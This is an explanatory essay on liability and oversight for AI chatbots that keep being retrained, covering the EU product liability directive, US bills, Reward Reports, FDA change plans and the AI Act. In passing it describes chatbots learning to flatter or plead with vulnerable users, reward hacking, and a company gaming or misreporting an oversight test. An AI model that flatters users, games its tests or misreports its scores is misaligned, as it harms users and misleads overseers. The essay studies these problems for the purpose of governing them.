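Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so $s$ is 0. The company releases the update and keeps the 0.6 million. If strict liability makes it pay for all the harm, $s$ is 1. The company would then lose 0.4 million on the update, so it keeps the old version. In general, it releases the update whenever it expects to pay for less than 60% of the harm.

Negligence law could in principle cover this case. Under the Learned Hand test, releasing the update at all is careless, because keeping the old version would cost 0.6 million and prevent 1 million of harm. A court that had these figures might agree, but courts usually examine how carefully a company did something, and seldom whether it should have done it or how often. The economist Steven Shavell based an argument for strict liability on this point in 1980.

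The point matters more when updates are frequent. A company that retrains its chatbot every month makes this decision twelve times a year. If the figures are the same each time, users suffer 12 million of harm, and the company earns 7.2 million while taking every reasonable precaution. A company that updates every five hours makes about 1,750 such decisions a year, and no court could examine the care behind each one. Strict liability gives the company a reason to estimate the harm itself before each release, using the test results and complaints it already has. It may also update less often, or wait until it knows more about the effects of the last update.

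### What the EU directive counts as a defective product

The largest new law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and Article 4 includes software among products. According to the recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company cannot limit this liability by contract, so a disclaimer in a chatbot's terms of service would not protect it.

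Information is not a product, however, so there is some doubt about whether the directive covers chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that the same is true of a chatbot's bad answer. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, finds it contentious whether the directive covers a stand-alone chatbot that gives medical advice to someone with a fever. He expects AI systems to count mainly as parts of physical products.

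That reading is hard to reconcile with the recital on software, which expressly includes standalone and cloud-based programs. The fifteen-year-old's family could also argue that the defect is in how the companion chatbot behaves night after night, not in any information it gave him.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users, and foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every possible side effect, so a warning would protect the companion company less than Hilbert's comparison with a die suggests. Even so, the directive does not make companies pay for all the harm their products do. A court might decide that the public accepts some risk from a useful chatbot, and then the company would owe nothing.

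Article 7 requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Unpredictability, which Matthias treats as a reason to excuse the maker, therefore does not excuse it here.

Courts will still need a standard for deciding when a learning product is too dangerous. Izquierdo Grau reports that one scholar would compare the product's risk with that of a human doing the same job. Others would ask whether the manufacturer could have avoided the behaviour by adopting a reasonable alternative, which comes close to the test for negligence.

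Izquierdo Grau would apply the provision on learning only to generative AI, because he assumes that only those systems keep learning. But many chatbots have fixed weights between releases, and a video recommender can keep learning without generating anything. The directive's rules on updates will probably matter more for most chatbots.

### Changes while the maker keeps control

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted chatbot keeps control while it runs the service. The recitals also mention machine-learning algorithms, so the defence would probably fail even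 if the chatbot had picked up the behaviour through a memory that nobody reviewed.

A developer can correct a system without conceding that it was defective, because under Article 7 the release of a better version is not enough to show that the earlier version had a defect.

Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change must meet two conditions to count as a substantial modification. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Under the recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification. A homework chatbot that gradually turned into a companion would probably qualify. A more flattering tone might not, especially if the company had predicted changes in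 tone in its initial risk assessment. Recital 128 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for learning that the provider planned and assessed in advance.

This classification matters most when another firm makes the change. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on a firm's own data could count as a substantial modification.

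The original developer is already liable for its own changes, so a substantial modification mainly affects the time limits on claims against it. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, and a substantial modification restarts the ten years. Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed limit is a poor fit for products that change, but grants that ten years may be long enough because technology becomes obsolete so quickly. A substantial modification would probably also bring an older chatbot under the new rules, since the modified product counts as a new one under the recitals.

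### Evidence and defences

The person suing still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they have made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. The boy's family could ask for the reward weights, the complaints about lost sleep and the test results for the checkpoints he used. The court would presume that the chatbot was defective if the company refused, if the chatbot had obviously malfunctioned, or if it had broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.

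Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The family would then only have to show that the defect or link was likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example and add that claimants need not explain how the AI system works. The company could rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

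The company might also point out that other users' clicks had trained the chatbot to plead. Under Article 13, however, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a third party's conduct contributed to the harm. The injured person's own fault can reduce the payment.

One remaining defence, which Article 11(2) leaves in place for software, undermines the case for strict liability. A manufacturer owes nothing if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at release or while the product was in its control. Supporters of strict liability most want companies to pay for these unforeseen harms.

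The defence is narrow, though. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company knew, so a company that ran no tests cannot rely on its own ignorance. A developer can try a checkpoint on simulated users before release, so it would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the pleading. The defence might succeed if the harm appeared only after months of use and nobody had seen anything like it. Member states can also remove the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for everything except products of genetic engineering.

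### From directive to national law

The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Member states must write the directive into national law, and until they do, a claimant generally cannot use it directly against a private company. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress, including Spain. Germany published its law in October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties such as software suppliers. This could help someone suing a firm over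 a chatbot it rents from a developer. At least four of the 27 states were therefore ready before the deadline. Others were not, including Ireland, which had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Britain is considering a similar change. The Law Commission proposed in October that the UK's strict product liability rules cover software and AI systems, and it expects to report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

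### Proposals in the United States

The nearest American equivalent is the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, developers would be liable for negligent design, including inadequate training, testing or fine-tuning, and strictly liable for defective systems. Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill defines an AI system as one that works towards "human- or machine-defined objectives", which seems broad enough to include a chatbot whose rewards come from another model.

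Under the bill, deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that deployers could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit came afterwards. This would be much harsher on developers than the EU's rule, because they could not have taken the liability into account when they chose past rewards.

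The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists no later action on its page for the bill.

Hawley has since proposed a plan based on fault. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that the plan would make companies liable for their agents' actions if they designed the agents recklessly, which is harder to prove than negligence. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents.

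Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 also includes strict liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) lists financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish among the harms the draft covers, so in that respect the draft goes further than the EU directive.

### Useful updates and risks with no history

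Critics of strict liability worry that it will discourage useful updates. In the invented example, suppose the update is also worth 0.7 million dollars to users, but the company cannot charge them for it. The total benefit of 1.3 million then exceeds the 1 million of harm, yet a company that has to pay for all the harm will not release the update. This could easily happen with a free chatbot.

At a parliamentary hearing on the German law, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce warned of higher prices and damage to Germany as a place to do business. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that he thought the draft covered too much and did too little to protect trade secrets.

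Strict liability can also encourage updates, because a company has to pay for the harm its old version causes. If the old version causes $2 million of harm and the new one causes $1 million, releasing the update saves the company $1 million. Strict liability mainly discourages updates that add harm. Some of these will be worth having, as in the earlier example, and the company may be able to make them profitable by reducing the harm or charging for the benefit.

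Insurance is a harder problem for AI makers than for the manufacturers Traynor assumed could easily insure themselves. Insurers can estimate from past claims how often bottles explode, and an exploding bottle usually injures one person. A new checkpoint has no history of claims, and a flaw in it can affect every user at once. Suppose one insurer expects 1,000 unrelated claims a year of $1,000 each, while another covers a 1% annual chance of a single $100 million loss. Both pay $1 million a year on average, but the second needs access to $100 million in case the loss happens.

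*Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability for firms that deploy AI agents as an unsettled question, and argues that the size of the risk would hold back the use of agents unless there is some way to manage and insure it. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an insurance trade notice, advises brokers to check existing policies for gaps before the new product liability law applies.

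Supporters can reply that the risk exists whether or not anyone insures it. If a company that knows its own system cannot find affordable cover, a lonely teenager is even less able to bear the loss. Insurers could start with low coverage limits, require certain tests before each update, and adjust their prices as claims came in. But a high initial premium might reflect the insurer's ignorance more than real danger, and a small developer might be unable to pay it.

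### Harms outside the directive and companies that cannot pay

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the directive could cover the boy who ended up in hospital. It would not cover the resident who lost her savings after a chatbot praised her business plan, because the recitals exclude purely financial loss, along with discrimination and invasions of privacy, unless some other law applies. Computer Weekly gives the example of bad career advice from a language model.

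The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025, as Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) recounts. Claims for these other losses therefore depend largely on national law.

This limits the directive's effect on the choice of reward. If half of the 1 million dollars of harm in the example is lost savings, the company expects to pay for at most half of the total, and it releases the update. The reasons for the limit include that financial losses can spread to a very large number of people and are hard to trace. But a chatbot trained to please its users may do much of its harm by leading them to make bad decisions and neglect friendships, which rarely results in a medical diagnosis.

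A company may also be too poor to pay. Suppose a start-up with 2 million dollars in assets is considering an update that has a 1% chance of causing 100 million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 1 million dollars, but the start-up can lose only its 2 million, so its expected payment is only 20,000. Strict liability will hardly affect its decision, and if the harm happens, the victims will receive at most 2% of what they lost.

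The directive offers victims some protection against this. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from the importer, and if a faulty component caused the defect, its maker is liable too. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of companies that have gone bankrupt, preferably without using public money. At the German hearing, the national consumer federation called for a fund like the one that protects package holidaymakers, if future cases showed a need.

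A fund would compensate victims but might do little to prevent harm. If every developer paid the same contribution, none would save money by choosing a safer reward. If insurance were compulsory, as it is for drivers, insurers could charge riskier developers more, but they would again have no loss history from which to estimate the risk. A regulator that could stop an unsafe update before release would not have to rely on the developer's ability to pay.

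## The view that approval and oversight must continue after release

Regulators usually check a product before it goes on sale. This works well for a kettle, because next year's kettles will be much the same as the one they tested. But a developer that retrains its chatbot every month may release twelve versions in a year, and a regulator who approved the first knows little about the twelfth. Some writers conclude that developers of such systems have a continuing duty to record what they reward, watch how the systems behave and correct them when something goes wrong. On this view, a developer can fail in its duty before anyone comes to harm.

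Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, puts the idea in mathematical form. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of acceptable situations, covering both the system and the people and institutions around it, and let $x(t)$ be the situation at time $t$. Running the system is responsible only if

$$x(t) \in \mathcal{R} \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

A test before release checks only how the system behaves at the start. If a chatbot becomes slightly more agreeable each month, each update may look too small to cause alarm, yet after two years some users may have stopped asking anyone else for advice.

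Basir's conclusion is stricter than a duty to monitor and correct the system. If any sequence of steps leads out of $\mathcal{R}$, no choice of reward and no later correction can guarantee that the system will never follow it. More frequent updates increase the risk. Suppose each update has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. A developer that updates monthly then has a 1.2% chance of at least one disaster in a year, while one that updates every five hours has a chance of about 83%.

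Basir proposes building in limits that make unacceptable situations impossible to reach. Engineers can do this for traffic lights by preventing them from turning green in two crossing directions at once. But nobody can prove that a chatbot will never give disastrous advice, so a more realistic aim for chatbots is to make such advice rarer and to notice it sooner.

### What a Reward Report contains

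Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports to support this kind of oversight. A Reward Report is a document that the developer keeps revising for as long as the system is in use. It has six parts:

1. **System details:** who runs the system, when the current reward function is in use, and whom to contact.
2. **Optimization intent:** what the system is for, why the designers chose repeated training over hand-written rules, what they measure, and which kinds of reward hacking they know about.
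3. **Institutional interface:** whom the system affects, and how those people can contest what it does.
4. **Implementation:** how the developer calculates the reward, collects the data and retrains the system.
5. **Evaluation:** which tests the system has passed, and how well they predict its behaviour in real use.
6. **System maintenance:** when the next review is due, what would force an earlier one, and what has changed so far.

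The second part separates performance metrics from oversight metrics. Performance metrics are the measures in the reward and any others the designers use to tune the system. Oversight metrics are measures the developer monitors but leaves out of the reward, and it has to explain both choices for each one. One good reason to leave a measure out is that a chatbot trained to do well on a test may learn only that test.

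The last part includes update triggers, which force a review ahead of schedule. A trigger could be a safety metric crossing a set threshold, or a group with the power to demand an audit doing so. This part also includes the changelog, where the developer records what changed, why, and what they learned.

Gilbert and colleagues see the changelog as the main difference between a Reward Report and earlier kinds of documentation. A model card describes a trained model and its performance, such as how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its makers collected it. If a developer published a new model card every month, a careful reader could see that the chatbot had become more agreeable, but would not know why the developer had changed the reward, what it expected to happen, or what evidence would lead it to reconsider.

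### The BlenderBot 3 example

Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from users. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could pick a complaint such as "Rude or Inappropriate". The report draws on Meta's public documents and correspondence with the chatbot's designers.

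Much of the report consists of gaps. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model or what would prompt a review. Users could do little to contest a message except vote it down. The entry on how Meta measured the reward is blank, and as of January 2023 the changelog had no updates to record.

The exercise exposed a weakness in the feedback. Users gave a thumbs-up to only about 4% of the largest model's messages and marked about 1% as off topic. If people vote only on unusually good or bad messages, the chatbot may have been less helpful than the votes suggested. Meta planned to train on those votes. The report's two kinds of metric can also be hard to separate, because it lists measures of safety under both.

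The other published examples cover a game-playing program, a film recommender and an imagined traffic-control system in California. In the traffic example, the designers find that they have been planning over too short a stretch of road. They consult the state's transport department, extend the stretch from 500 to 800 metres and record the change.

All of these are researchers' demonstrations. Large AI developers now routinely publish model cards, or longer "system cards", with new models, but none appears to have adopted Reward Reports. So there is no evidence yet on whether keeping a Reward Report prevents harm.

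### A specimen for a flattering chatbot

The table is a shortened, invented report for the business-advice chatbot from earlier, whose developer raises the weight on thumbs-up from 0.3 to 0.4.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The company trains and runs the chatbot. The current reward function took effect on 1 March. |
| Optimization intent | Goal: good advice in a friendlier tone. Performance metrics: accuracy and usefulness (weight 0.6) and thumbs-up (weight 0.4). Oversight metric: the share of 500 deliberately weak business plans that the chatbot praises. Known failure: flattery. |
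| Institutional interface | City business offices offer the chatbot to residents. Residents can complain to a named member of staff. |
| Implementation | The company retrains the chatbot every month on the previous month's clicks. Few users click, so the clicks may not represent the rest. |
| Evaluation | The February checkpoint praised 6% of the weak plans and the March checkpoint 8%. The test does not show what users do with the advice. |
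| System maintenance | Monthly review. Trigger: if a checkpoint praises more than 10% of the weak plans, the company does not release it and reviews the reward. Changelog, 1 March: raised the thumbs-up weight for a friendlier tone; expected no more flattery. |

In April the company trains a new checkpoint with the same reward weights but with March's clicks, and the checkpoint praises 70 of the 500 weak plans, or 14%. The trigger requires the company to keep the March checkpoint in service and review the reward. The company sets the weight back to 0.3 and notes in the changelog that its expectation was wrong. A single approval in March would have missed the problem, because the March checkpoint passed and the company did not change the reward function before training the April one.

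A numerical trigger also needs a large enough test. If the chatbot's true rate stays at 6%, a test with 500 plans will almost never give a result above 10%. With only 50 plans, the result would exceed 10% by chance about 8% of the time, or roughly once a year with monthly tests. These false alarms may lead staff to ignore real ones.

### Approving changes in advance

The company in this example sets its own trigger, but for medical devices in the United States, a regulator can review such limits first. Under a 2022 change to the law, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the agency agrees, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

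The FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and how the update reaches users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For example, a manufacturer might sell a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. The program's plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new kinds of scanner, provided that each version finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. Under the plan, the manufacturer could not release a version that finds 90%. Looking for tumours would be a new intended use outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to apply to the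 FDA again.

A similar plan for the business chatbot could allow any thumbs-up weight from 0.2 to 0.35, as long as each checkpoint passes the weak-plan test. Raising the weight to 0.4 would need new approval. The plan would work well against flattery, which the developer already knows how to test for, but less well against effects nobody has thought to measure, such as users asking their friends for advice less often.

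Changes can also cause problems outside the product the plan covers. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first program retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A given score now means something slightly different, so the alarm program may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

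### What the EU's AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before release for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. A system needs a new assessment if someone later modifies it substantially. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes from this requirement if the provider, roughly the developer, set them out in advance and documented them.

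Schnurr shows how hard these rules can be to apply with the example of a retailer that buys a program for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the program on the past year's applications, which could slightly change how it treats different groups. It is also unclear when the retailer adjusts the scoring weights in the vendor's settings menu, which changes no code or training data but may change who makes the shortlist. Changing the weights of a reward raises the same difficulty.

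Much therefore depends on how the provider described planned changes in the first assessment. Schnurr points out that the provider has a strategic choice about how broadly to define them. A broad enough description would leave few changes unplanned. Changes must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, which the provider usually writes as well.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a provider treats an update as routine if it lowers the selection rate for older applicants by less than one percentage point. Twelve updates of 0.8 points each would lower the rate by 9.6 points. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though this would add to companies' costs. The trigger in the specimen avoids the problem by using a fixed limit of 10% instead of a maximum monthly change.

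Schnurr would otherwise keep routine updates outside the rules, so that fear of a new assessment does not stop companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series that included Schnurr's paper, and they would benefit from this reading of the rules. But the concern is reasonable, because an update may fix a safety problem.

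Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect the system's later inputs. A recruitment program that learns from successful hires has this problem because it has no data on how well the people it rejected would have done, so an early mistake about them can persist. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows more companies to use sensitive personal data to find and correct such bias, under strict conditions.

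Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after release. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents.

It can be hard to say when release begins, because developers often try an update on a small share of users first. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 permits such tests for high-risk systems if the provider meets conditions that include registration and participants' informed consent. Schnurr finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most chatbots. In an ongoing reward process, users who try a new version may be both testing it and supplying its next training data.

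Most of these rules probably won't apply to the flattering chatbot, because giving business advice and keeping someone company are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If so, it needs no first assessment, and there is no approved baseline to compare later changes with. Its provider must still make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, and the Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm also applies.

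### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the current dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
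| Duty to inform users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to Digital Policy Alert, the monitoring duties in Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the rules that define which of these systems are high-risk do not apply until 2028, so it is unclear how much authorities can enforce before then. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template for providers.

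High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to release early and then leave the design alone. Monthly retraining on new clicks alters a system's weights but arguably not its design. If retraining does not count as a design change, a company could keep changing how an old system behaves without having to assess it.

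### Memory without retraining

The bank-service experiment by Tablan and colleagues showed that a system that stores lessons in a memory can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to changes to an AI system, which includes more than its model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read the Act's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" as covering memory that builds up in use. Schnurr's list of changes that could affect a system's risk includes new data sources and revised standing instructions. So a provider probably cannot avoid the rules just by showing that the weights are unchanged.

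Not every stored memory is a substantial modification. A recruitment program might store a manager's preference for short summaries. If the provider described this kind of memory in its first assessment and tested it, the change is almost certainly exempt. But the program might also store a rule that people with career gaps make poor candidates. This rule could disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children, so it could affect compliance with the high-risk rules, and the provider is unlikely to have planned for it.

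In practice it would be difficult to say when the modification happened, because a memory grows with every conversation, whereas retraining produces a new checkpoint that someone decides to release. Each customer's program may also have a different memory, so testing the program with an empty memory will not show exactly what any customer is using.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. A provider could make the drift easier to trace by logging each stored rule with the feedback that led to it and testing the program with customers' real memories in place.

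### Fixed versions or continual learning

The simplest way to keep an approval valid is to stop changing the system. The developer would freeze each version before testing it and release the next one only after a new assessment. The developer could then test the exact version users will get, and an investigator could later examine the same one.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue against fixing a system's policy at release if the system still receives a reward signal and operates in a world too complex for it to have learned the best possible policy. A fixed policy becomes outdated because the system's own actions change its surroundings, the surroundings also change for other reasons, people revise their goals, and situations come up that training did not cover. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts,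 a fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning continues to work.

Their commercial examples include Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor collects users' reactions and updates the model every one and a half to two hours. With this kind of training, Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 the ride company Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers, and it brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. These results show that learning from real use can improve a product and raise revenue, but not that an update every two hours is better than a monthly one trained on the same data and reviewed more carefully.

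Behdin and colleagues also dispute the argument that fixed policies are safer, saying that as the world changes, a fixed policy either becomes less safe or needs people to step in. They recommend constant checks on a learning system and a fallback policy in case it behaves unexpectedly. They are right that freezing the weights does not remove the need for monitoring. A frozen chatbot may keep recommending a medicine after doctors have found it dangerous.

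Behdin and colleagues' argument applies only where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted". A completed ride is close to what both the driver and the passenger want, but a thumbs-up for a chatbot is a much weaker sign that the user received good advice. If the signal is poor, faster learning may only make the chatbot flatter people sooner. Behdin and colleagues would also like systems to decide for themselves when and how to update, which would remove the point at which a person decides to make a change and can be asked to justify it.

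The choice is partly about how often to release. Suppose a version's monthly losses from being out of date start at zero and grow by $a$ dollars each month, and each release costs $C$ dollars to review. If the developer releases a new version every $T$ months, its average monthly cost is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}$$

This is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2C/a}$. With invented values of $45,000 for $C$ and $10,000 for $a$, the best interval is three months. If automated tests cut the cost of a review to $5,000, the interval falls to one month. If reviews still cost $45,000 and miss an expected $35,000 of harm per release, it rises to four months. The formula assumes that each new version fully matches current conditions, which may not be true of a chatbot trained on a poor proxy.

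A developer could also let the system learn continuously in private and release only the checkpoints that pass review. But some training methods, including Cursor's, need users' reactions to the latest version, so waiting a month for approval would delay the learning as well as the release. That delay seems easier to accept for a chatbot that talks to lonely teenagers than for a program that suggests code, because programmers can usually spot and reject a bad suggestion.

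### Whether the record would mean anything

Critics of these proposals may doubt that more paperwork would change how companies behave. A company could complete all six parts of a Reward Report with sentences such as "we take safety seriously and monitor it continuously". Numerical triggers are harder to satisfy with vague statements, because anyone with the test results can see whether a checkpoint exceeded the limit. But the company also chooses the limit, and if the business chatbot's developer had set it at 30% instead of 10%, the April checkpoint would have passed.

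A company that writes its own report also has reasons to leave things out. Courts can order companies to disclose such records, so its lawyers may prefer vague entries to a frank changelog that could help someone sue. In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues propose that Reward Reports be open to third-party audits and court challenges. Their intended readers include trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations. Gilbert and colleagues also hope that designers of safety-critical algorithms will become more like civil engineers, with qualifications that public authorities certify.

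The amount of outside checking varies a lot. The FDA reviews a change control plan and can refuse it. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment. A regulator could strengthen this arrangement by having an outside body keep the 500 weak plans secret and run the test on every checkpoint. The company could then neither train the chatbot to recognise the plans nor misreport the score. An automated test could keep up with frequent updates, but people could not read a full report every few hours.

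Outside testers can still overlook harms if they check only what the company chose to measure. The specimen has a test for flattery because somebody at the company thought of it, but no test for whether residents stop asking an accountant for advice. The residents or the city's accountants might have suggested one if the company had asked them.

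## The view that affected people should help decide what is rewarded

The company in the last example could ask residents what to test and still decide alone what to reward. In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues write that choosing a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy", because a widely used system changes the surroundings of people who never chose to use it. A program that manages a power grid might cut off some homes when demand is high, or it might save money that a city could spend on cheaper power for poorer residents. A video app trained to maximise watch time can affect an election, even for voters who never open it. On this view, the people affected should have a say in the reward before the system runs, as well as a claim for damages afterwards.

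### Two rewards for one junction

One of the white paper's main examples is a hypothetical learning system that controls the traffic lights at a busy city junction and could settle on either of two plans.

| | People per hour | Average wait, plan A | Average wait, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, one per car | 1,000 | 10 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Bus passengers, 40 per bus | 400 | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |
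| Pedestrians | 300 | 60 seconds | 25 seconds |

Suppose the reward penalises each second that a vehicle waits. A full bus then counts the same as a car, and pedestrians don't count at all. Vehicles wait a total of 10,500 seconds an hour under plan A and 25,200 under plan B, so training favours plan A. If the reward instead penalises each second that a person waits, the totals are 48,000 seconds an hour under plan A and 40,500 under plan B, so training favours plan B. Each driver waits 15 seconds longer under plan B than under plan A, but each bus passenger waits 30 seconds less and each pedestrian 35 seconds less.

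Engineers can work out both totals, but they can't calculate whether a second in a warm car should count the same as a second on the kerb in the rain, or whether the city should discourage driving.

The system also changes the traffic. Suppose the city starts with plan A, and after a year of long waits 150 bus passengers and 100 pedestrians have switched to driving. If the average waits stay the same, plan A now causes 37,000 person-seconds of waiting and plan B causes 41,250. Even the reward that counts people is now higher for plan A, because some of the people plan A kept waiting have become drivers.

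Gilbert and colleagues worry most about a single company whose self-driving fleet grows to cover a whole city. Voters have some control over a ride service that the city runs, and a city can turn down a start-up that applies to operate in one district. But a dominant fleet operator would in effect decide alone which burdens the public bears. It might offer to work out the best reward from its own data, which could look more efficient than boycotts and arguments over zoning. Gilbert and colleagues object that people use those arguments to decide what a good outcome is in the first place.

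### Four design choices

The reward is one of four design choices that Gilbert and colleagues discuss, and they link each to a risk.

| Design choice | What can go wrong | Their name for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | With a short horizon, a car slams on the brakes at stop signs. With a long one, it may crawl along to save fuel. | Inappropriate flow (of information) |
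| What earns a reward | A robot rewarded for getting close to the exit of a maze goes around the maze instead of through it. | Reward hacking |
| What the system observes | A car at a four-way stop tracks its distance from other cars but ignores drivers' gestures and pedestrians' gaze. | Regulatory capture |
| How many learning agents interact | Cars that all minimise travel time change how traffic flows for everyone else. | Goodhart's law |

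Some of these labels fit better than others. Bad braking has little to do with the flow of information. Planning whole journeys has more to do with it, because the fleet needs data on where people are going, which they may have shared only to book a ride.

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator serves the industry it should control. Gilbert and colleagues use the term for a city that redesigns its roads and rules to suit the cars' sensors. They quote Andrew Ng, then on the board of a self-driving car company, who suggested working with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate". Similarly, when ordinary cars spread, pedestrians who crossed where they liked came to be seen as a problem, and they largely lost control of the streets. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, make the same point about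 a car whose sensors monitor only the road surface, a design that shifts the burden of safety from the car's designers to pedestrians.

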